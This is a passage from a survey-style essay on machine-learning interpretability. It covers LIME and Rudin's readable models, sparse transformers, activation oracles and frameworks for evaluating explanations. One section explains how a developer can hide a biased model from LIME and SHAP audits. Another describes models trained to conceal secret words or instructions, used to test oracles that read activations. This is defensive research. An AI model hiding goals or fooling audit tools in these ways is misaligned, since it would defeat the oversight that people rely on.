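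This is a serious problem for surrogates fitted to records of real people. LIME partly addresses it, because it can change a defendant's race, keep everything else the same, and test whether the score changes. But this requires access to the model, which the owner of a proprietary model may refuse. It can also produce combinations of features that no real defendant has.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

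Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin thought that restricting people to readable models often reduces accuracy. Rudin called it a myth that such a trade-off must exist. Her claim was mainly about structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, like age or number of arrests.

Her main example is a rule list that the CORELS program learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reported that these three rules were as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information per person. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

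CORELS chooses the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The formula closely resembles LIME's, since both add a measure of error to a measure of complexity. But LIME's error measures disagreement with a black box, while CORELS's measures wrong predictions about what people actually did. An ordinary accuracy test will therefore reveal an inaccurate CORELS list.

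The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than producing it with a standard learning algorithm. A 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered a readable model instead and won a prize. She reported no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes.

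Rudin also suggested why this might happen often. A limited dataset usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. The argument is plausible for predicting arrests or defaults, where chance limits how well any model can do. It's weaker for recognising objects in photographs, where Rudin agreed that deep learning had brought major gains.

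For images, she proposed networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. The similarity scores aren't post-hoc, because the network uses them to calculate its answer. But they come from a special layer at the end of an otherwise ordinary deep network, and a reader still can't see why two bird heads are scored as similar.

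The two sides were mostly talking about different kinds of data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin took their hardest cases from text, images and sound, while Rudin took hers from courts, hospitals and banks, which often keep their records in tables. Rudin suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The ban seems sensible for tabular data, and it would not affect most of the cases that worried Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin.

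### How local is "local"?

A LIME explanation is meant to hold only near one case, so it depends heavily on how "near" is defined. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) examined this at the Stockholm workshop in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They pointed out that for tabular data, LIME draws its artificial cases from across the whole dataset, then gives more weight to those closer to the case being explained. They suspected that features with a broad influence would obscure features that matter only locally.

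Researchers trained a tree ensemble on a standard toy dataset in which the two classes form interlocking half-moons. LIME produced similar boundaries for three points in different parts of the dataset, following the model's overall shape, even though the model's real boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

Their remedy was to find the nearest point at which the model's decision changes and to draw the artificial cases from around that point. They then measured how well each surrogate agreed with the model in a small sphere around the original case, using a score such as the AUC, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

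| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a narrower neighbourhood | Laugel and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

LIME's score of 0.67 on the credit data is poor for a method meant to be locally accurate, and narrowing the neighbourhood barely helped. The figures depend on the size of the sphere, which the paper gives as 5% of the largest distance in one place and 20% in another.

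The remedy also changes the subject of the explanation to the boundary a borrower would have to cross to get a different decision. Describing that boundary may not show what drives the borrower's current score. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) dropped the assumption that there is a "right level of locality" and let users vary it. That seems wise, but it means two honest analysts can give one borrower different explanations of the same decision.

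### Hiding a biased model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) also showed, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, that a dishonest developer can exploit the artificial cases. Because these cases often look unlike real people, the developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not in the cases LIME uses to test it.

They tried this on records of 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden models decided purely by race in the first two datasets and purely by gender in the third. LIME should have ranked race or gender first, but it ranked an innocuous feature first in 100% of test cases for the defendants and the communities, and in 91% for the loan applicants. The models still made the same biased decision in every real test case. In one defendant's explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero.

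SHAP, a related method based on game theory, was somewhat harder to fool. The developers kept the sensitive feature out of first place in 84% of cases for the defendants, 100% for the communities and 85% for the loan applicants, but those models reproduced the original biased decisions less reliably, in 75% to 91% of cases. Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood made no difference.

The experiment shows that a surrogate can match the model on all the altered copies and still be wrong about every real applicant. It doesn't measure how often LIME misleads people about models built in good faith. Researchers have since worked on defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025). A three-rule list doesn't need a defence, because anyone reading it would see a rule about race. An auditor would have to look inside a neural network to find such a rule without relying on artificial cases.

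### Where mechanistic work belongs

Mechanistic interpretability examines a model's internals, but usually only after training, so it doesn't fit neatly into either half of Lipton's division. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions a similar case, trying to work out what a trained model's parameters do, and counts that aim as transparency even though the analysis is post-hoc.

Mechanistic researchers are claiming decomposability, one of Lipton's three levels of transparency: they are trying to show that parts of the network have meanings a person can grasp. They can't be claiming simulatability, because nobody can work through a large language model's calculations by hand. The designers of a readable decision tree choose its questions, or at least the features the questions refer to, but the parts of a neural network come from training, so researchers have to find out whether they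 mean anything.

Many mechanistic studies first translate a network's activations into learned features and then trace how those features affect each other. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) warned in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions. Rudin's objection applies here too, since a simplified replacement for the inside of a model can be wrong in the same way as one for the whole model.

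### Networks trained to be read

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the translation by training networks that are easier to read from the start. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

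They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. At equal overall performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense ones.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit near the start responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component, an attention head, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

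To check the circuits, the researchers removed everything else, and the model could still do the tasks. When they removed only the circuit, performance fell severely. They also used one circuit to predict mistakes. The model decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, both in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions of surprising failures are better evidence than a plausible diagram. However, the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, at about a day each, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

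*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested decomposability more directly, one weight at a time. The researchers deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places. Then, on new text, they restored the weight only where the description applied. A description passed if the places it covered accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, the places outside it accounted for at most a quarter, and it covered no more than half of the text.

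In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% of the nonzero weights passed the test by their strictest measure, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description, even in a network trained to be readable. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

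These networks are close to what Rudin recommended, models whose form makes them readable, but they do show a trade-off. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed size, greater sparsity made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved in both interpretability and capability, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing than dense models of similar ability. This doesn't refute Rudin, who denied only that a trade-off is necessary and was thinking mostly of tabular data. For language, though, sparse models need so much more computing that the researchers don't expect them ever to match the best dense ones.

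They therefore also tried training a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an existing dense one, with links that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The sparse model is a surrogate, and it could still misrepresent the dense model that people use. Unlike LIME's surrogates, it has to match the dense model's internal steps as well as its outputs, so it is less likely to reproduce those outputs through a different process.

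### Translating activations into text

Other researchers train one language model to read another's activations and answer questions about them. The answers closely resemble the text explanations in Lipton's scheme and, like them, may not faithfully describe how the model being explained works.

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the approach in 2024 as LatentQA. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they gave the target model a prompt that set up some attribute, such as a persona, and recorded the model's activations. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the attribute, and a reader model learned to answer the questions from the activations. One limitation the review lists is that the reader model's skill may not carry over to other activations.

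In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained reader models on more varied material, about a million examples. The reader models answered questions about personas, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and used a passage's activations to predict the words before or after it. The researchers then tested the reader models on other models with planted secrets. In a game called Taboo, for instance, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it.

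When the oracle read activations from the whole prompt, it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a test with hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat every earlier method on three of the four kinds of test. These tests meet Lipton's demand for a stated objective and evidence, because the objective was to uncover hidden information and the researchers knew the right answers.

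An oracle's correct answer may reveal little about what the model was doing, because the oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle answered open questions about the person correctly about 14% of the time in the open-weight models, up from about 5% without training, and 35% of the time in Claude Haiku 3.5. So the oracles could recover some information from the activations that wasn't in the prompt.

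They acknowledged that an oracle is itself a black box, since it doesn't show how it reaches its answers, and that it often guesses wrongly. Rudin had complained that someone who explains a black box with a second model has two models to troubleshoot. With an oracle, the second model is about as hard to understand as the first.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix the vague and invented answers. They blamed part of the problem on the LatentQA training questions, many of which they thought a reader couldn't answer from the activations. To replace these questions, they had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. The oracle had to answer them from the first part's activations.

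With this and other changes, the chance-adjusted score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They still described the gains in capability as marginal and found that the oracles often invented things. On the Taboo task, using activations from a single position, one answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten attempts gave the same answer, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

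Checking whether an oracle's answers agree can give a useful warning, but it measures only consistency, and an oracle could be consistently wrong. On Taboo, the researchers could check the answers because someone had planted the word. Bauer and colleagues hope that a newer method, natural language autoencoders, will provide training material drawn from the activations themselves. They also note that in many settings a user can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

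## Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 proposal to define interpretability by how it is tested

Lipton had asked researchers to say what an explanation is for and then show that it works. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and Been Kim, by then at Google Brain, proposed three levels of testing for doing this, from experiments with professionals at work to measurements that need no human participants.

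Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal came from the researchers around the workshops, but it was not a workshop paper. It appeared seven months after *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, and the 2017 volume, which Kim co-edited, doesn't include it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thanked two workshop participants, Kush Varshney and Hanna Wallach, for feedback. Doshi-Velez had already given a talk on the subject at another conference in 2016. In *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared asking for interpretability to asking for "good predictions", a reasonable wish that means little until someone chooses a measure. Kim and Doshi-Velez then taught the material in a tutorial at ICML 2017, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. On their slides, they described the contents as "largely based on our paper".

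### "You'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim identified two common ways that researchers supported claims of interpretability. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared that a type of model, such as rule lists or linear models with few inputs, was interpretable and then looked for the best model of that type. Both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

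Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this was reasonable, since people are the right judges of what people can understand, but it leaves practical questions unanswered. Suppose a bank is choosing between a linear model with eight inputs and a model that compares each applicant with eight past borrowers. Both are sparse in some sense, but this approach gives the bank no way to tell which is easier to understand.

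Doshi-Velez and Kim used a dictionary entry to define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Krishnan's later objection, that nobody has said what it is to understand an algorithm, applies to this definition too. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that "explanation" had no settled formal definition and proposed to derive working definitions from experiments. In practice, this makes the meaning of interpretability depend on which test is chosen.

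### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that not every model needs an explanation, giving as examples programs that choose advertisements, sort mail by postcode or keep aircraft from colliding. People can do without explanations if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if researchers have studied the problem and tested the system in real use enough to trust it. Otherwise, they argued, the need for interpretability comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that part of the problem is missing from its formal statement.

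Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Suppose the bank's model gives a borrower a 10% chance of default, with a margin of error of four percentage points because the training data contain few similar borrowers. The bank can measure that uncertainty, allow for it in the interest rate and reduce it by collecting more data. But if the bank also wants to treat applicants fairly and trained the model only to predict repayment, the model's objective is incomplete. The margin of error doesn't reflect the missing goal, and collecting more loan records wouldn't add it.

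Doshi-Velez and Kim described several ways a problem's specification can be incomplete. A scientist wants knowledge, which nobody can fully specify as a target for training. An engineer can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A lender may guard against the kinds of discrimination it knows about and miss others. A hospital may design a system to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Even when two goals are well defined, such as privacy and accuracy, people may not know how much of one they must give up for the other.

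This is close to Lipton's view that people ask for interpretability when they can't formalise what they want. Doshi-Velez and Kim added that the need for interpretability can disappear once a goal is formalised. Privacy and fairness researchers had formally defined some of their goals and could then pursue them without interpreting anything.

It is hard to know when a problem is fully specified. Predicting deaths from pneumonia, an example Kim and Doshi-Velez used in their tutorial, looked well specified until someone read a model and found a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. A long record of safe use, as with aircraft collision avoidance, is a better reason to go without explanations than not knowing of any gaps in the specification.

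### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests by who takes part and what they do. The bank examples here are invented.

| Level | People | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Usually experts in the field | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers use explanations to find applicants the model wrongly refused |
| Human-grounded | Often members of the public | A simplified task | Online volunteers predict whether the model will approve an invented borrower |
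| Functionally-grounded | None | A formal measure that stands in for interpretability | A program counts the rules in the model |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure whether the system serves its purpose, but they are slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted them to include a comparison with explanations written by people, since a method that helps loan officers may help them less than a colleague's explanation would.

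Human-grounded tests are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Functionally-grounded tests are the cheapest but rest on the most assumptions. For example, a new method that produces shorter rule lists improves interpretability only if shorter lists are easier for people to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought such measures most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. They also accepted these measures for immature methods and for cases where an experiment would be unethical.

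The test should also match the claim. A paper that offers a tool for doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing something close to a doctor's task. A paper about a faster way to find short rule lists can just measure the lists. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, had already included tests at two of these levels. Its experiment with wolves and huskies was human-grounded, and its check that LIME recovered the right words was functionally-grounded.

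### Forward and counterfactual simulation

For human-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three tasks. The simplest is a forced choice, in which people pick the better of two explanations, so it measures what people like. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) repeated a warning that human judges favour simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on them may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

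The other two tasks have right answers. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The linear model from earlier computes a score of 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt and lends if the score is above zero. For a borrower with an income of 6 and a debt of 4, the score is 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, so the correct answer is "refuse". That answer is correct even if the borrower would have repaid the loan, because the person's task is to predict what the model will do.

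In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. Here the answer could be a debt below 3.75.

Forward simulation is related to Lipton's simulatability but easier to satisfy, because someone can correctly predict the model's outputs with a rule of thumb instead of working through its calculation. If the model approves 90% of applicants, a volunteer who always answers "approve" will score 90% without reading anything, so a fair test needs a balanced set of cases or a comparison group that sees no explanation. Researchers have since given versions of this test to language models in place of people.

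The task also penalises some unfaithful explanations, because a surrogate that disagrees with the model will lead people to wrong answers. The task can't detect a surrogate that reaches the same outputs in a different way, which was Rudin's worry about COMPAS.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

Testing every method on every real task would take too long. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a table with a row for each task, a column for each method, and cells recording how well people did each task with each method. One cell, for example, might record how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

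With enough cells filled, a program could look for a few hidden factors that explain the pattern, much as a film service predicts ratings from a viewer's tastes and a film's qualities. The usual technique, matrix factorisation, gives each task i a short list of numbers uᵢ and each method j a list vⱼ, chosen so that

performance of method j on task i ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In an invented example, the first factor is speed and the second is detail. A bedside diagnosis might have the values (0.9, 0.1), an audit for discrimination (0.2, 0.8), and a short rule list (0.8, 0.3). The rule list's predicted performance is then 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 at the bedside and 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 in the audit. A researcher with a new method could test it on a few tasks, estimate its two numbers and predict the rest of its column.

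A real program would produce the numbers without labels, and researchers would have to work out what they meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed that tasks might differ in how much time the user has, how expert the user is, which part of the problem is incomplete, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. They guessed that methods might differ in the number and kind of *cognitive chunks*, the basic units of an explanation. For a doctor, "neurological disorder" may be one chunk that covers dozens of diagnoses.

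Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that filling in the matrix would be expensive, since each cell needs an experiment in a real application. To make this easier, they suggested shared collections of problems, such as clinical cases in which the doctor has information about the patient that the model lacks. They also suggested checking their guesses about the factors with cheaper human-grounded experiments.

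### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, ran experiments of this cheaper kind in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). The explanations were sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from general knowledge, and wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time.

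Participants did three tasks: choosing a recommendation that fitted the rules, checking one they were given, and saying whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed. The last is a simpler form of counterfactual simulation, because participants are told what changes. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, and kept 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions.

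The researchers then estimated how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| Addition to the rules | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Only new concepts had a statistically clear effect in both versions, and repetition had no clear effect in either. This matters for functionally-grounded measures because designers of rule sets had worked hard to reduce repetition by keeping rules from overlapping. CORELS, the program Rudin favoured, adds a fixed penalty for each rule. By these estimates, a line that introduces a new concept should carry a penalty several times larger than an ordinary line.

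People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a separate line defined a concept and the other rules referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggested that the extra definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and thought this was why the differences appeared in response times instead. So the results show how much effort it takes to use the rules, but little about when people misunderstand them. But people made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, perhaps because they had to simulate the model first and then compare.

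### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Lage and colleagues measured how easily people could use an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and colleagues asked whether a readable model also helps people make better decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

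The simplest version of the model used two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version kept these numbers and added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the prediction. For the ordinary apartments in the test, both versions gave the same price after rounding, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

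The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four of the groups had a model and the fifth did not. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, a task called forward simulation. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

People who saw the two-input formula were much better at predicting the model's output than the other three groups. Their average errors were about 0.9 standard deviations lower, going by the reported test statistics. But they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

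The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. One invented apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, far too much for a small flat, even one with two extra bathrooms. People who could see a formula gave estimates that were on average about $37,000 closer to the model's bad price than those of people who saw a black box, even though seeing a formula should have helped them notice the problem. The effect was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

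It also appeared in a second experiment, in which the researchers divided all prices by ten to make them more familiar to people outside New York. Among 750 new participants, the gap was about $7,000, or a third of a standard deviation.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw a formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

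weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the two-input formula and the eight-input black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the last experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula did worse than those who didn't, as before, but among those who were warned the difference was not significant. This fits the distraction account well and suggests a simple remedy, which is to have a separate program flag unusual cases.

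These results complicate the plan to validate simple measures with people. A functionally-grounded test would count things like the number of inputs and the visibility of the formula. An experiment on forward simulation would have supported both measures, but one on catching errors would have counted against visibility. A measure can therefore be valid for one task and misleading for another, which is a good argument for the matrix and against any single score.

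Transparency can still help people find errors. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. They had time to study the model and a reason to look for weaknesses, whereas the participants had a dozen apartments to price for a flat fee. The experiments also covered only one kind of model, and all the participants were laypeople. Estate agents might notice the extra bathrooms at once, but checking that would require an application-grounded test.

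### A rival definition

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, emphasized knowledge rather than the user's performance. They defined interpretable machine learning as using models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". They considered knowledge relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem it has chosen.

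They judged an interpretation by three standards. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits the data. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned, which is close to faithfulness. *Relevancy* is whether the interpretation is useful to its audience. If doctors in an experiment do no better with an explanation, a researcher can't tell from that result which standard wasn't met. The model may be wrong about pneumonia, the explanation may misrepresent the model, or both may be accurate but of no use to doctors.

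Murdoch and colleagues also required stability, meaning that nobody should interpret a part of a model that changes when the data or the model change slightly. One of their cautionary examples came from a lawsuit over Harvard admissions. A logistic regression by the university's own research office gave being Asian and not from a low-income family a coefficient of −0.418, which suggested a lower chance of admission. When Harvard's expert added other variables, the effect of race was no longer significant. Lipton's vaccination weight has the same problem. Murdoch and colleagues thought the analyses on both sides were flawed, because such tests can establish association at best.

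Murdoch and colleagues' definition suits scientists better than auditors. A biologist uses a model to learn about genes. An auditor checking the husky classifier needs to learn that it relies on snow, which is a fact about a bad model and its training photographs and reveals little about huskies. Murdoch and colleagues did count auditing as a use of interpretation, but it fits their definition awkwardly. Räz's distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world with one would have helped here.

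They also criticized researchers for often showing a few hand-picked interpretations that looked reasonable, a practice they called "limited and unfalsifiable". They suggested testing methods on data generated by a known process, an approach that later benchmarks developed. To show relevancy, they preferred using an interpretation to solve a real problem. In one of their examples, researchers had extracted interactions between genes from an ensemble of trees trained on fruit-fly data, and 80% of those interactions were correct. They also considered studies with people vital, but complained that these usually relied on online workers rather than the specialists a method was meant for.

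### Methods without defined uses

By 2021 there were many more interpretability methods, but researchers had made little progress in connecting them to tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers optimised narrow technical objectives while claiming broad uses such as "debugging" or "trust". Their diagram shows eight technical objectives at the top, the uses at the bottom, and a cloud in place of the evidence that should connect them.

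They recommended treating explanation methods like a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but nobody expects either to give a general understanding of the patient. Each explanation method should likewise have a *target use case* narrow enough to test.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's running example is a hypothetical network that detects tennis rackets in photographs. "Debug the model" is too vague a task to test, so a team would need a more specific one, such as finding out whether the network detects rackets by looking for a tennis player. The team could train some networks on photographs in which rackets and players nearly always appear together and others on photographs without that pattern, then check whether the explanations distinguish the networks that rely on the player from those that don't. Only then would the team ask data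 scientists to make the same judgement from the explanations.

Chen and colleagues distinguished a method's *faithfulness*, whether it meets its technical objective, from its *usefulness*, whether it helps someone with the target use case. Tests of faithfulness are functionally-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, while tests of usefulness usually need people. Researchers often tested faithfulness and then claimed usefulness. Chen and colleagues also wanted teams to try ordinary tools first, citing a study by Bansal and others in which just showing people the model's confidence was competitive with dedicated explanations.

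This is largely Doshi-Velez and Kim's programme with a more practical starting point. A team that begins with one narrow use can finish a useful study without filling in the matrix, but its result may not carry over to the next use. The matrix was meant to predict when results would carry over.

Experiments with people are still rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 included terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some kind of study with people.

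The percentage probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. A keyword search may pick up papers that make no claim to help anyone understand a model, and may miss studies that used unusual terms for their participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule also exempts papers that improve on a measure others have already validated. But 128 studies, spread over all the methods and tasks in the field, are too few to have validated many measures.

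## Interpretable to whom: definitions that name an audience

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability by what a human can understand, but a bank's developers and its borrowers need different things. Three papers at the 2017 and 2018 workshops therefore discussed who the audience was. One allowed the audience to be another machine, which has since become common practice.

### δ-interpretability

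In *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues at IBM defined interpretability relative to a *target model*. The target can be a person, but it can also be a linear model, a decision tree or something with superhuman abilities. A procedure gives the target some information, and researchers compare the target's errors before and after. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

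e(M_T(I)) ≤ δ × e(M_T)

Here M_T is the target, I is the information, and e is the expected error on a chosen range of cases. A lower δ is better. If information from the neural network reduces the share of borrowers that the bank's linear model misclassifies from 20% to 15%, δ is 0.75.

The target must also be able to use the information. A linear model can accept new weights or input features, but it can't use information about how two features interact, because its formula has no interaction term.

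Their main example comes from a 2010 study of Taiwanese health insurance claims by Hsien-Yen Chang and Jonathan Weiner, who wanted to predict people's future medical costs. A complex model used 264 clusters of diagnoses. The target was a linear model that used only 32 broad groups, and its average error was 103.64% of the average person's cost. Chang and Weiner selected 19 of the 264 clusters and added them to the linear model, which reduced the error to 95.83%:

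δ = 95.83 ÷ 103.64 ≈ 0.925

The improved linear model was even slightly more accurate than the complex one, whose error was 96.52%.

In the other example, the target was a semiconductor engineer. Dhurandhar and colleagues fitted a list of at most four rules to records of 8,926 silicon wafers, each with thousands of measurements. The engineer read the rules, traced a problem to some gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers that failed to meet the specification fell from 20% to 19%, so δ is 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95. The result comes from one engineer, and nobody knows what the engineer would have found without the rules.

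Values of δ from different tasks aren't comparable. A method for choosing typical examples of handwritten digits scored 0.24, which isn't necessarily better than 0.925, because its target had started with 200 examples picked at random. δ can also exceed 1. A technique for making networks harder to fool scored 1.27, meaning that the network made 27% more errors on ordinary images. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore added a second number, γ, for robustness. It compares the target's extra error on altered test cases before and after it receives the information. For this technique γ was 0.8, so the extra error shrank by a fifth.

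*TIP* (2018), a longer version of the paper, compared the procedure to a teacher and the target to a student. A parent who can't follow the lesson can still test the child before and after. If the child does worse, *TIP* called the teacher "interpretable but bad". But the child might also do worse after misunderstanding the lesson, and the parent couldn't tell which had happened.

The comparison also points to a more serious problem, since a teacher can raise a student's marks by handing out the answers. Similarly, if the bank trains its linear model as a surrogate for the network, the linear model may well improve even though nobody has learned how the network decides. The definition allows this, and even allows the procedure to be an "oracle" that supplies useful information without any complex model behind it. *TIP* requires the target to come from a simpler class of models, often one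 that people can read, so someone could at least study the improved linear model. They would learn about borrowers, but they would learn about the network only to the extent that the linear model imitated it.

Like Murdoch and colleagues' definition, this one suits scientists better than auditors. On the task of telling huskies from wolves, learning that the classifier relies on snow would leave δ at about 1.

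One remedy is to count errors against the model's outputs instead of the correct answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a network to predict another model's outputs from the inputs plus whatever an explanation method picked out as important, and compares it with an identical network trained without the explanations. Explanations that reveal the correct answers to the original task then help only when the model gives those answers. An explanation could still give away the model's output, though, because the predicting network also receives explanations for the test cases.

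### Audience and beneficiary

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017), also from the Sydney workshop, suggested a similar measure with a useful restriction. One agent gives another a limited amount of information, and researchers measure how much the second improves. A beginner at chess can use the advice "try to control the center" in many games, whereas a list of the right moves would be far too long to send. The limit therefore excludes most answer keys, although the message still needn't be about the model.

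Most of Weller's paper is about human audiences. It lists eight types of transparency, using the word more broadly than Lipton did, to include explanations of single decisions:

| Type | Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Debug or improve the system |
| 2 | User | Get a sense of what the system does and might do in new situations |
| 3 | Society | Become comfortable with its strengths and limits |
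| 4 | User | Check or challenge one decision |
| 5 | Expert, perhaps a regulator | Audit a decision in detail, for example after a crash |
| 6 | Safety testers | Monitor the system and test it against standards |
| 7 | User | Feel comfortable enough to keep using the system |
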